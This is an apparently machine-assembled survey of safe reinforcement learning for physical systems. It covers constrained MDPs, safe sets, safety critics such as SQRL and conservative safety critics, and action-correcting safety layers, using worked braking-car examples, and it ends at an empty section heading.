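# Learning safety from unsafe trajectories or from a safe set in reinforcement learning

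## Safety constraints, safe sets and the data they can be learned from

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a task by trial and error. At each time step, it observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. Its policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and it learns by changing this policy to increase its total reward. The agent discovers what an action does by taking it. A bad action is harmless in a video game, but on a robot arm or in a car it can break the machine or hurt someone. Safe reinforcement learning aims to keep such harm within limits.

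Engineers can prepare an agent in two main ways before it acts in the real environment. They can train it on recorded accidents, so that it recognises what leads up to one, or they can train it on data from a region where nothing goes wrong and keep it close to that region while it learns. Both are forms of pre-training, which uses data that exist before the agent starts to learn its task in the real environment. During the online training that follows, the agent acts in that environment and its mistakes do harm.

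### Reward, cost and limit

The usual mathematical model of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function r, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted sum of rewards.

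A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Kushwaha and colleagues credit to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, adds a cost function c and a limit d. The cost measures damage or danger in the way that the reward measures success. The problem becomes:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at time t, and E is the average over everything that chance decides.

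Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) write in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that keeping the cost separate from the reward, instead of subtracting it, prevents the agent from earning a high reward through harmful behaviour. Many algorithms still combine the two internally by maximising r − λc, where λ is the weight on cost. They raise λ when the measured cost exceeds the limit d and lower it when the cost is below d. An agent that starts with λ too low will therefore exceed the limit for a while, until λ has risen enough.

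The limit applies to an average, so a policy can meet it and still be unsafe in some episodes (an episode is one run of the task from start to finish). Suppose a crash has a cost of 1, everything else has a cost of 0, there is no discounting, and the limit is 0.1 per episode. A policy that crashes once every ten episodes on average satisfies the CMDP's constraint. That may be acceptable for a robot that drops toys, but other systems must meet the condition at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot joint's torque limit, which can ruin the hardware if exceeded even once.

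The CMDP can express this stricter demand too. A constraint here is a condition the agent must not break, and a violation is a time step at which the agent breaks it. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) uses a cost that is 1 in a state that breaks the constraint and 0 elsewhere, and ends the episode at the first violation. Without discounting, the expected cost then equals the probability that the agent ever violates the constraint, so a limit of zero rules out violations.

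### Safe at the end, or safe throughout

An algorithm that solves a CMDP perfectly can still do a lot of damage during training. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that many CMDP algorithms ensure safety only once they have converged and may break the constraint while they learn. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) separates the violations that add up during training from the expected violations of the final policy. If a car hits a wall 500 times in training and never again, its final policy has no violations, but the 500 collisions still matter unless they happened in a simulator.

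Safety during learning is a separate requirement. The policy that the agent runs must keep its expected cost below d in every episode, not only the last. Wendl and colleagues state that an agent may perform poorly while it learns but must remain safe.

To meet this requirement, the agent needs some prior knowledge, because it learns by acting and must have some reason to believe that even its first action is safe. Vignola and colleagues call the problem ill-posed without prior knowledge, because nobody can certify a policy as safe without assuming something about how the system behaves. Their guarantee assumes a rough model of the system with a known bound on its error, and at least one policy that is safe under every model within that bound. Pre-training is one way to obtain this prior knowledge.

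### Doomed before anything has gone wrong

Satisfying a constraint now does not guarantee satisfying it a second later. For example, a car that can brake at 2 m/s² starts 10 m from a wall, and the constraint is that its position must not exceed 10 m. A car with speed v and maximum deceleration a needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, which is 4 m at a speed of 4 m/s. At that speed, the driver can still stop in time up to the 6 m mark, but after that the car will hit the wall whatever the driver does.

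At 7 m, for example, the car is 3 m from the wall but needs 4 m to stop. Even with full braking, it hits the wall one second later at 2 m/s. Until then, the constraint holds and the recorded cost is zero.

The safe set is the set of states from which some policy can avoid violations forever. In the example, it contains every position x and speed v for which v²/4 ≤ 10 − x. A car at 2 m/s is in the set up to the 9 m mark, and a car at 6 m/s only up to the 1 m mark. The safe set is a subset of the states that currently satisfy the constraint, and it is usually smaller.

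In *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of braking task with a vehicle that can brake at 10 m/s² and chooses an action ten times a second. They tested a controller that uses model predictive control (MPC): it plans several steps ahead with a model, executes the first action, and plans again. When the controller checked the constraint only a few steps ahead, some runs that began inside the safe set still crashed because it detected the obstacle too late. With a ten-step check, it stayed safe from almost everywhere in the safe set.

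They also trained a reinforcement learning policy on the task. After 10 training iterations, it could keep the car safe from only a small region of states. After 10,000, that region was nearly as large as the planner's. So a state can be in the safe set, because a good driver could avoid a crash from there, even though the agent's current policy would crash. Any estimate of danger that assumes the current policy will, to some degree, confuse states that are unsafe for any driver with states that the policy can't yet handle.

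Papers in this area use "safe set" in two senses. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) uses it for the states that satisfy the constraint now, and uses "feasible set" for those that stay safe under a given policy. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) follows the same convention and gives the example of a fast vehicle close to an obstacle, which is in a "safe" state but can no longer avoid violating the constraint. *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) uses "safe set" for the states from which a known safe policy never breaks the constraint, which is the sense that matters for pre-training.

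Hao and colleagues point out that the expected cost in a CMDP does not directly show whether a state will lead unavoidably to a violation. They add that violations become rarer as the agent improves, so it has less to learn from.

### What the data look like

The most detailed kind of data consists of single transitions, each recorded as a state, the action taken there, the next state, and a flag that is 1 if the agent broke the constraint. Thananjeyan and colleagues collected such records for their navigation tasks by starting the agent in various places and steering it at the nearest obstacle. These records can be produced without performing the task. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) suggest sources of such failures that carry little risk: a simulator, a slow-moving robot, a session with a human standing by, or existing records of car accidents.

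A coarser option is to label whole trajectories. A trajectory is a recorded sequence of states and actions, and an unsafe trajectory contains at least one violation. These labels are easy to collect because a person watching a recording can often tell that a run went wrong without being able to say when. The learner must then infer when it went wrong. If the car hits the wall, the label "unsafe" applies equally to the harmless first metre, the crossing of the 6 m mark and the collision.

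Successful runs carry information about safety even though they contain no violations. If a car drove to a parking space without touching anything, each state it passed through had at least one safe way onward, the one it took. If chance plays a part, though, the car may just have been lucky. Thananjeyan and colleagues cite earlier work, some of it their own, that starts with such demonstrations and improves on them using model predictive control.

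The last kind of data comes from running a backup policy, which is available from the start and safe but performs the task poorly. Gronauer and colleagues used simple textbook controllers that hold the system steady near its starting state. They recorded 8,000 samples for each task, which is less than three minutes of operation at 50 readings a second. These data need no labels, but they cover few states because the controllers keep the system near where it started.

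"Pre-training on a safe set" can therefore mean several things. Gronauer and colleagues start with a safe set, and the learner studies how the system moves while a backup controller keeps the system inside the set. Other methods start with successful runs and build the safe set from them. Wendl and colleagues start with a conservative policy, trained in a simulator or on existing data with penalties that discourage it from entering unfamiliar situations. The agent falls back on this policy when it runs into trouble. The data used to train a conservative policy may well include violations, as long as the policy itself avoids them.

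The three practices also fail in different ways. A backup controller may be less safe than its designer believed. A set built from successes may be too small to be useful, or may include a state that the agent survived by luck. A policy that is safe in a simulator may be unsafe on a real machine, which is why Wendl and colleagues have to assume a bound on the difference between the simulator and the machine.

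### Does an agent have to see accidents?

Srinivasan and colleagues write that "learning to be safe requires visiting unsafe states", which they present as an apparent conflict between learning and safety. They address it by letting the agent fail during pre-training, where failure is tolerable, and then apply what it has learned to a task where failure is unacceptable.

Some methods need recorded data that mix safe and unsafe trajectories. Examples are SQRL, by Srinivasan and colleagues, which learns to predict failures, and Recovery RL, in which a second policy takes over when danger is near. Gronauer and colleagues argue that the need for unsafe data can limit the use of such methods on real robots. Their own method, X-MPSC, checks each action by planning ahead and needs only safe data.

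The objection has force where only the real machine can produce realistic failures, but even there it does not always rule out collecting them. Thananjeyan and colleagues ran Recovery RL on a physical robot, an expensive and delicate surgical research arm, and gathered violations by steering the arm at printed obstacles. Gronauer and colleagues tested X-MPSC on four simulated tasks and left real robots to future work. Whether collecting unsafe data is acceptable depends on how much harm a violation does, and brushing against a plastic block does far less harm than crashing a car.

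X-MPSC can do without accidents because the designer writes the constraint down in advance, which has little to do with the quality of safe data. In the car example, an engineer who knows that the wall stands at 10 m can let the agent practise braking far away from it, measure a deceleration of 2 m/s², and work out the 6 m mark without a single collision. If the agent had no information about the wall, it could practise in the same spot indefinitely and learn nothing about it.

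So a method needs a constraint, which defines the states that count as violations, the dynamics, which describe how the system moves in response to actions, and a backup policy. The designer either supplies each of these or leaves it to be learned. The dynamics can change while the constraint stays the same. On an icy road where the car brakes at only 1 m/s², the wall is in the same place, but a car at 4 m/s now needs 8 m to stop and leaves the safe set at the 2 m mark.

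| Method | Constraint | Dynamics | Backup policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQRL (Srinivasan and colleagues) | learned from flags on unsafe states | no explicit model | none; the agent takes the action with the lowest predicted risk |
| Recovery RL (Thananjeyan and colleagues) | learned from flags on unsafe states | learned, in the version that plans ahead | learned |
| X-MPSC (Gronauer and colleagues) | given as limits on states and actions | learned | given |
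| SOOPER (Wendl and colleagues) | cost function learned in the practical version | learned | given when online training starts |

A flag gives much less information than a formula. It marks a violation when one occurs, while a formula covers every state, including those the agent has never visited. So when X-MPSC breaks the constraint less often than SQRL, the difference in data is only one possible explanation.

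### Ensembles and epistemic uncertainty

A learned dynamics model is reliable only near its training data, and an agent that explores will move away from those data, so it needs a way to detect when this happens. A common method is to train an ensemble of models, usually neural networks, on the same task and data but from different random initial settings. Their predictions agree where data are plentiful and diverge where data are too thin to constrain them. Wendl and colleagues use the standard deviation across the predictions to measure epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty due to lack of data. More data would reduce this uncertainty, but not the random effect of a gust of wind.

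Suppose five models have learned the car's braking from records that cover only dry roads, and the car reaches a wet stretch. The models might predict decelerations of 1.0, 1.2, 1.5, 1.8 and 2.0 m/s². An agent that uses the average, 1.5, allows 5.3 m to stop from 4 m/s. If the true deceleration is 1.2, the car needs 6.7 m and hits the wall. An agent that plans to stop safely under all five models allows 8 m and avoids the wall, but it also brakes early on roads where it doesn't need to.

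Vignola and colleagues compared these two rules on a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around a barrier of tyres, after pre-training on recorded drives of the real car. The car stayed within its cost limit throughout online training when the constraint was enforced across the whole ensemble, but incurred higher costs when it was enforced only on the average estimate. The test used only three random seeds, but two simulated tasks gave the same result.

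The models in an ensemble can agree and still be wrong, because they share their data and often their design. If the wet road allowed only 0.8 m/s², for example, all five predictions would be too optimistic. Vignola and colleagues can prove safety with high probability when they draw enough models for at least one to be close to the truth. The proof can require many models, though they found that far fewer were enough in practice. It applies to Gaussian processes, which are statistical models with an explicit measure of uncertainty, but not to the neural networks used to drive the race car.

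## Predicting future violations with a safety critic

A flag marks a violation only when it happens, which is too late for the car in the braking example because its last chance to stop was at the 6 m mark. A safety critic is a function learned from these flags. Given a state and a proposed action, it estimates the discounted probability that a violation will follow. The agent can reject any action whose estimate exceeds a threshold.

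### From flags to forecasts

Let c be 1 if the current state violates the constraint and 0 otherwise, and suppose that an episode ends at its first violation. Let K be the number of steps until that violation if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. The critic's value is the average of γᴷ, which counts as 0 when no violation ever comes:

Q(s, a) = E[γᴷ]

If the current state is a violation, K is 0 and the value is 1. Otherwise, K is one step plus the number of steps from the next state, s′. The one step contributes a factor of γ, and the remainder is the critic's own value for s′ and the next action, a′. Together, the two cases give a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of one state through the value of the state that follows it:

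Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

The factor (1 − c) stops the count at the first violation, so the value stays between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, the value would be the probability of ever violating the constraint. A smaller γ gives less weight to violations further in the future.

Srinivasan and colleagues use this equation to train a neural network. For each recorded transition, they compute the right-hand side with a slightly older copy of the network, then adjust the network to bring the left-hand side closer to it. Training first raises the values of actions that led straight to a violation, then the values of the actions that led up to them, and so on backwards, so nobody has to label the moment when a violation became unavoidable.

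The equation also shows why a critic cannot learn to predict a kind of violation that is absent from its data. If c is 0 in every record, Q = 0 everywhere satisfies the equation. Suppose a household robot has recorded many collisions with furniture but has never fallen down the stairs. All its records from the top of the stairs end without a violation, so the critic learns that the risk there is close to zero. It might still give a high value to a new hazard that resembles an old one, but training does not ensure this.

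A penalty on predicted cost cannot deter an agent from an unsafe action if its cost model predicts no cost for that action. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) illustrates this with a choice between a safe action, with reward 0 and cost 0, and an unsafe action, with reward 1 and cost 1. The agent's learned cost model was trained without any examples of the unsafe event, so it predicts a cost of 0 for both actions, and the agent picks the unsafe one for its reward. The real cost then exceeds the limit, and the algorithm repeatedly raises the weight on cost. The agent's choice never changes, because the weight is multiplied by a predicted cost of 0.

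### How the discount factor and the threshold work together

With γ = 0.9, an action that leads to a certain violation k steps later has a value of 0.9ᵏ. This is 0.9 for a violation one step ahead, 0.59 at five steps, 0.31 at eleven and 0.28 at twelve. An agent that rejects every value above 0.3 therefore avoids certain violations up to 11 steps ahead and ignores those further off. Other settings give very different ranges:

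| Discount factor γ | Steps ahead at threshold 0.05 | At threshold 0.1 | At threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 28 | 21 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 298 | 229 | 119 |

This range has to cover the time that the agent needs to avoid a violation. Suppose the car chooses an action ten times a second and drives at 4 m/s, and the critic evaluates each action as if the car brakes fully from the next step on. At the 5.9 m mark, the car can still stop if it brakes now. If it coasts for one more step, it will hit the wall 16 steps from now. Coasting therefore has a value of 0.9¹⁶, or 0.19, which a threshold of 0.3 allows. The agent first rejects coasting when the car is 3.3 m from the wall, but the car needs 4 m to stop. With a threshold of 0.1, the agent would reject coasting at the 5.9 m mark.

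A lower threshold also leaves the agent fewer actions to choose from. If an action has probability p of causing a violation k steps later, its value is p · 0.9ᵏ, so a threshold of 0.1 rules out any action with more than about an 11% chance of causing a violation at the next step. On a noisy system, that may include every action that makes progress on the task. A low threshold can also reject harmless actions because of the network's errors. If their estimates are around 0.08, a threshold of 0.05 rejects them all.

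Because the value depends on both the probability of a crash and its delay, a certain crash in 12 steps has the same value as a 31% chance of a crash at the next step. A designer who considers the first much worse cannot use a single threshold to reject only the first.

### The policy behind the estimate

The next action a′ in the Bellman equation has to come from some policy, so the critic estimates the risk of taking an action and then following that policy. The estimate can be very different for another policy.

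The critic can also evaluate the car at the 5.9 m mark for a driver who never brakes after the current step. The car then hits the wall 11 steps from now, whether it coasts or brakes during this step. Both actions therefore have a value of 0.31, and a threshold of 0.3 rejects both, even though a driver who kept braking would stop 10 cm short of the wall.

Srinivasan and colleagues describe a dilemma in training a safety critic. The critic needs diverse data with many unsafe situations, which reckless behaviour supplies. But if it learns from the whole history of training, including the random policy at the start, it may rate a cautious action as unsafe because reckless actions followed it in the records. The researchers therefore train the critic on the behaviour of the policy it constrains. After a safe action, that policy continues with actions the critic accepts, so the outcome reflects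 what a careful agent would do next.

Their implementation departs from this by taking a′ in the Bellman equation from the unconstrained policy, although the constrained policy still gathers the data. They explain that the critic is too pessimistic early in training and wrongly rejects most safe actions. The unconstrained policy takes more risks than the constrained one, so this should raise the critic's risk estimates and make it more cautious.

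Even without the shortcut, a critic for the current policy will reject some actions after which a better policy could stay safe, so its estimates have to change as the policy improves. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) updates the safety critic faster than the function that guides the policy, so that the critic can keep up with the policy.

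### SQRL: fail first, then learn the task

SQRL, short for safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning, has two phases. In pre-training, the agent practises an easier or less dangerous version of its task, where failures are tolerable. It learns with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that rewards the policy for varying its actions as well as for doing the task. The varied actions lead the agent into many kinds of unsafe situations, which the critic needs in its training data.

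From time to time, the agent runs several complete episodes under the critic's control. Srinivasan and colleagues store these in a small, separate buffer of recent data and use them to update the critic. During these episodes, the agent picks actions whose estimated risk is just below the threshold, so the data concentrate on borderline cases, where a wrong estimate is most likely to change what the agent does.

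The agent masks risky actions. It draws several candidate actions from its policy, discards those whose estimated risk is above the threshold, and chooses among the rest according to their probability under the policy. If it discards them all, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. In the experiments, this action typically steadied the robot but left it unable to earn much reward for the rest of the episode.

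In the second phase, fine-tuning, the agent starts from the pre-trained policy and learns the target task. Masking continues, and the agent now maximises its reward plus a Lagrangian penalty term, ν · (ε − Q(s, a)), where ε is the threshold. The weight ν grows while the estimated risk Q(s, a) exceeds ε. Masking already blocks risky actions, but the penalty also trains the policy to stop proposing them. Without it, the policy could keep proposing actions that the mask blocks, leaving the agent few to choose from.

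Both γ and the threshold need tuning for each task. Srinivasan and colleagues tune them during pre-training because tuning on the target task would be unsafe. With their defaults of 0.7 for γ and 0.1 for the threshold, the critic flags a violation that is sure to happen only when it is six or fewer steps away.

They also prove that every policy during fine-tuning keeps its discounted probability of failure below the threshold, but the proof relies on assumptions that they do not impose in the experiments. The critic must be exactly right, the pre-training data must cover every state and action that the agent meets later, and every state that satisfies the constraint must have an action that can lead to another such state. The braking car breaks the last assumption because, just before it hits the wall, no action can prevent a violation at the next step. The proof therefore does not hold as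 it stands for machines with momentum, which are the ones that most need a forecast.

### What SQRL achieved

Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL on three simulated tasks. They compared it with plain SAC and four earlier safety methods, and pre-trained and fine-tuned every method the same way.

The navigation task has a narrow bridge between two pits of lava, with a longer and safer way around. Random noise disturbs the agent's movements, so crossing the bridge risks a fall. All the methods learned to reach the goal, but only SQRL stayed safe while learning, with falls in about 1% of cases. In a separate test, the agent took the detour when the threshold was 0.05 and crossed the bridge when it was 0.2.

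On the second task, a four-legged robot practised running at 0.3 m/s and then had to learn to run at 0.4 m/s. With SQRL, it fell about 5% of the time during fine-tuning, roughly a third as often as with SAC. SQRL also learned faster and more steadily, because falls end an episode early and reduce the agent's reward.

The third task was to turn a cube in a five-fingered robot hand with 24 joints. The agent first practised quarter turns and then had to rotate the cube one and a half times as far. SQRL dropped the cube least often of all the methods, but SAC became better at the task because SQRL's critic was too cautious.

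These failure rates leave out failures during pre-training, which lasted between 50,000 and a million steps depending on the task. SQRL moves failures to a pre-training environment where they do less harm, so its advantage depends on having such an environment and on it being similar enough to the real task. In one check of this on a robot, the four-legged robot also coped when the friction under its feet rose by 25% after pre-training.

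Recovery RL uses the same kind of critic, and Gronauer and colleagues used SQRL as a baseline for X-MPSC.

### Overestimating risk on purpose

An agent without a safe practice environment has to train its critic while it learns the task, so the critic is least accurate at the start, when the agent relies on it most. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by making the critic overestimate risk where it has little evidence. The method (CSC) needs only a flag that marks failures.

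They train the critic by minimising the usual squared error in the Bellman equation plus an extra term:

α · ( E[Q(s, a) for actions in the data] − E[Q(s, a) for actions from the current policy] )

Minimising this term lowers the estimated risk of actions in the records and raises it for actions that the policy would choose now. If the policy still behaves as it did in the records, the two effects cancel out. If it has started to favour an action that it has hardly tried, the estimated risk of that action rises. The weight α sets how strongly the term affects the estimates. The term is adapted from conservative Q-learning, a method for learning from fixed datasets that underestimates the reward of unfamiliar actions. Bharadhwaj and colleagues reverse the sign because it is more cautious to overestimate risk than to underestimate it.

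Before each step, the agent draws actions from its policy until it finds one whose predicted risk is below a threshold. After 100 failed attempts, it takes the least risky one. The threshold is (1 − γ) times the amount by which the allowed failure rate d exceeds the failure rate in the previous round of training. With γ = 0.99, d = 3% and a previous failure rate of 1%, the threshold is 0.0002. This is low enough to reject an action that is certain to lead to failure at any point in a 500-step episode. If the previous failure rate exceeds d, the threshold falls below zero and the agent always takes the least risky action it can find.

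Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the failure probability of each new policy during training is at most

d + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · M/(1 − γ)²

Here ζ is the error from measuring the failure rate on a limited number of samples, and Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates risk. The number δ caps how much the policy may change in one update, and M measures how much the new policy's actions can alter the risk in the worst state. The bound is therefore tighter when the critic is more pessimistic and the policy changes more slowly.

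The bound is much weaker as a numerical guarantee. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, as in the experiments, and M at its maximum of 2, the last term is 2,800, while a probability can't exceed 1. Canceling that term would require a Δ of about 28, but the critic's output is at most 1. The theorem shows whether changing each setting raises or lowers the risk, but unless M is tiny in practice, it doesn't certify that any particular robot is safe.

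A further theorem bounds the total number of failures. If the designer tightens the limit in proportion to 1/√t as training goes on, the total grows no faster than the square root of the number of samples, so four times as much training would bring at most about twice as many failures.

The experiments covered five simulated tasks: two kinds of vehicle avoiding traps, a robot arm pushing a block without toppling it in one task and without leaving a marked area in another, and a four-legged robot walking. CSC cut the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier methods and earned similar or higher rewards. An earlier method that used an ensemble of 20 critics to judge risk also eventually reached a failure rate near zero, as did constrained policy optimization (CPO), a standard algorithm for CMDPs, but CSC got there much sooner.

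CSC still failed quite often at the start, even with the limit set to zero. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute this mainly to the untrained critic's errors, and they accept that an agent must fail a few times if it learns about failure only from its own experience. Average failures fell below the limit after about 500 episodes. A critic can also be too pessimistic. If it rejects every action, the agent cannot act, so the search stops after 100 attempts.

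A small amount of pre-training data helped considerably, reducing failures for every method and most clearly for CSC. Bharadhwaj and colleagues gave the agent 1,000 records from the car task, each labelled unsafe if the car was in a trap and safe otherwise.

### Rare violations and risk estimates that are too low

Most algorithms in this family now learn a more general quantity, the discounted sum of future costs, which can account for costs that recur, such as time spent above a speed limit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual design as a pair of critics, one for reward and one for cost, which the algorithm combines using the adjustable weight λ. The cost critic's most dangerous error is an estimate that is too low, which CSC guards against.

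Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, explain how the critic comes to underestimate cost. When an agent has exceeded its limit, it looks for the action with the lowest estimated cost, so it tends to choose actions whose cost the critic underestimates. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 0.5, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6. The lower estimate is 0.4 three times out of four, so it averages 0.45. The Bellman equation then passes this underestimate back to earlier states.

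Gao and colleagues checked for this error in CPO and in a widely used Lagrangian method by comparing the critics' estimates with the true average cost over 1,000 episodes. The critics underestimated the cost throughout training.

The problem gets worse as the policy improves, because a critic trained on recent data then has fewer violations to learn from. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) points out that such a critic can forget kinds of failure it once recognised. SQRL runs this risk because its small buffer of recent episodes, which keeps outdated reckless behaviour out of the critic's training data, also discards old accidents.

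Newer designs keep the data from accidents. Ju and colleagues store safe and unsafe records in two separate buffers and draw a fixed share of each training batch from both. Gao and colleagues keep a memory of unsafe states and add an extra cost to any state that resembles them. The size of this extra cost depends on how far recent estimates were from the measured cost. On four simulated running tasks, their agent stayed within its cost limit throughout training.

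Their method also did better than two simpler remedies. Taking the larger of two critics' estimates reduced the error but did not remove it. Adding a fixed amount to every cost lowered performance, and adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3. Extra caution seems to help most when it applies to the states that are actually dangerous.

Disagreement among an ensemble of critics can also indicate where to be cautious. For learning from fixed datasets, *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) trains several cost critics and uses their average plus a multiple of their standard deviation, so the estimate rises where the critics disagree. *Safety Modulation* (2025) instead adds a term to the critic's training that keeps it from overestimating future risk.

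Ju and colleagues also replace the discounted sum. Their critic estimates the probability that a robot will stay upright for the next H steps, which separates the probability of a failure from its delay. It learns directly from labels that record whether a failure occurred within those steps. Old labels reflect the behavior of old policies, so the method has a milder form of SQRL's dilemma. Failures that occurred many steps later get less weight in training because they are less informative about the original state.

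In a simulated test, a four-legged robot trained on flat ground and then had to walk on uneven ground while random pushes or errors in its own movements disturbed it. It completed more runs than a standard robot or one whose safety check covered only one step. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best. With 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and became so cautious on unfamiliar ground that the robot was sometimes less successful.

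Rao and colleagues address the rarity of violations by replacing the flag with a safety margin, a number such as the distance to the nearest wall, which becomes negative when the agent breaks the constraint. Their critic estimates the smallest margin that the agent will have from now on. The critic can then also learn from near misses, because the margin shrinks before a violation occurs. But someone has to define and measure the margin in every state, which requires far more prior knowledge than a flag. The trained agents had almost no violations in simulated tests, but this result doesn't cover violations during training.

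Pre-training still makes a large difference in recent work. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) applies a critic to options, which are actions that last several steps, in a simulated driving task. The agent must avoid a military zone at all times and the streets around a school during school hours. When the critic learned during the task, the agent committed 87% fewer violations than the same kind of agent without safety measures, and 83% fewer than one with a Lagrangian penalty. With a pre-trained critic, the agent committed almost no violations.

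## Correcting or replacing unsafe actions

When a safety critic rejects an action, the agent must still act at that time step. SQRL searches its own policy's proposals for a safer action, but there may not be one. Other methods either adjust the proposed action just enough to make it safe or switch to a second policy that has learned to recover from unsafe situations. A safety filter is a component that checks each proposed action and changes it if it looks unsafe.

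### The smallest safe change

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, designed a filter for machines whose danger shows up in a measurement. Their examples include the temperature in a data centre, the angle of a robot's joint and the distance from a car to an obstacle. They call such a measurement a safety signal, and the designer sets a limit C that it must not exceed. (A distance must stay above a minimum, so its sign is reversed.)

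The filter, which they call a safety layer, predicts how an action will change the signal one step later:

c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s) · a

Here c(s) is the current reading of the signal, c(s′) is the next one, and a is the action, written as a list of numbers such as the thrust of each engine. A small neural network takes the state and outputs g(s), a list of the same length that gives the effect of each part of the action on the signal. The model is linear in the action, so doubling the action doubles the predicted change.

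Dalal and colleagues trained the network on 1,000 episodes per task, in which the agent started in a random place and took random actions. An episode ended at the first violation or when time ran out. Each step supplied a reading, an action and the next reading, and training minimised the squared error of the network's predictions. Logs from a machine already in use would also work, whoever controlled it, because the model needs only single steps.

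The safety layer benefited more from varied data than from accurate predictions. It worked less well when the agent repeated one random action throughout each episode, even though the network's error on test data fell.

Once trained, the layer looks for the action closest to the proposal that keeps the predicted reading within the limit. The answer has a simple formula:

λ = max(0, (g · a + c − C) / (g · g))

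corrected action = a − λg

The numerator is the amount by which the predicted reading exceeds the limit. If it is negative, λ is zero and the action does not change.

Suppose the signal is 0.8, the limit is 1, g is (1, 0) and the policy proposes (0.5, 0.2). The predicted signal is 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, which is 0.3 over the limit. Since g · g is 1, λ is 0.3 and the corrected action is (0.2, 0.2), which brings the predicted signal down to 1. The second number stays the same because it has no effect on the signal. If g were (1, 1), both numbers would raise the signal, so the layer would lower each by 0.25 and return (0.25, −0.05).

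Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks. In two, a ball had to follow a moving target inside a bounded region, and in the other two, a spaceship had to reach a target without touching the walls. With the layer, the agent never broke a constraint during training in any of the ten runs per task. The same learning algorithm without the layer broke constraints often, even with a penalty for approaching the boundary, and it never learned the spaceship tasks. These results exclude the random episodes run before training, which could end in a violation.

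The safety layer hardly depends on violations, because the designer supplies the signal and its limit. The network only has to learn how actions change the signal, which it can do far from the limit. In this respect, the layer is closer to X-MPSC, which also gets its constraint from the designer, than to SQRL.

### When one step is too few

A linear model can miss a danger completely. For example, a motor heats up whichever way the current flows. If the training data contain positive and negative currents equally, the best straight-line fit is flat. The model predicts that current has no effect on temperature, so the layer never intervenes.

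The formula also assumes that only one limit matters at a time. Suppose two signals are both at 0.8 with a limit of 1, and each increases by a different component of the action. If the policy proposes (0.5, 0.4), the layer corrects only the larger excess and returns (0.2, 0.4), which still lets the second signal reach 1.2. Dalal and colleagues had no trouble with this in corners, where two walls meet, in their tasks. For cases where it might be a problem, they suggest using the distance to the nearer wall as a single signal.

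Momentum is the most serious difficulty. In the example of the car that brakes at 2 m/s² and must stop before a wall at 10 m, the signal is position and the action is acceleration. The model predicts that a coasting car stays where it is, because the predicted change is g multiplied by an acceleration of zero. An engineer could add the missing term for speed, but the correction would still come too late. At 4 m/s, with ten actions a second, a car at 9.5 m can coast for one more step and reach 9.9 m without breaking the constraint. To stay within the limit at the next step, it would then have to brake at 60 m/s², thirty times harder than it can.

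Dalal and colleagues handle momentum by setting the limit short of the real boundary. In the spaceship corridor, which is 1 unit wide, the layer starts to correct actions 0.05 from each wall. This was enough for the spaceship, but the right gap depends on speed. For the car, a gap of 4 m is right at 4 m/s. At 6 m/s, the car needs 9 m to stop, so it hits the wall. At 1 m/s, it needs only 0.25 m, so the gap unnecessarily puts 3.75 m of road off limits.

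In *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping*, Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018) kept the idea of a small correction but learned the limits on actions from examples. In their method, CERES, an action that makes failure inevitable, such as accelerating after the last chance to brake, is a negative example even if the crash comes many steps later. A neural network takes the state and returns a few linear inequalities that the action must satisfy. It is trained so that positive examples satisfy all of them and negative examples break at least one.

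After a crash, it is usually unclear which action made it inevitable. The last action was certainly bad, and actions long before the crash were fine, but those in between are uncertain. CERES puts the agent back into the states that these uncertain actions led to and lets a second policy, trained only to survive, try to recover. If it survives for a set number of steps, the action that led to that state counts as positive, and so does every earlier action in the run. If several attempts fail, that action and all later ones count as negative.

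CERES requires a way to return the agent to any chosen state, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible on a real machine. Its labels also depend on how well the recovery policy works. If the policy has not yet learned to brake properly, CERES will label safe actions as dangerous.

Pham and colleagues tested CERES on an agent that had to reach a target among randomly placed obstacles. The agent received higher rewards in fewer iterations than one trained with the same learning algorithm without constraints, and it could learn even when the distances to the obstacles were given only to the constraint network. They reported rewards without counting collisions separately, so the results show little about how safe the agent was while it learned.

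### Handing control to a recovery policy

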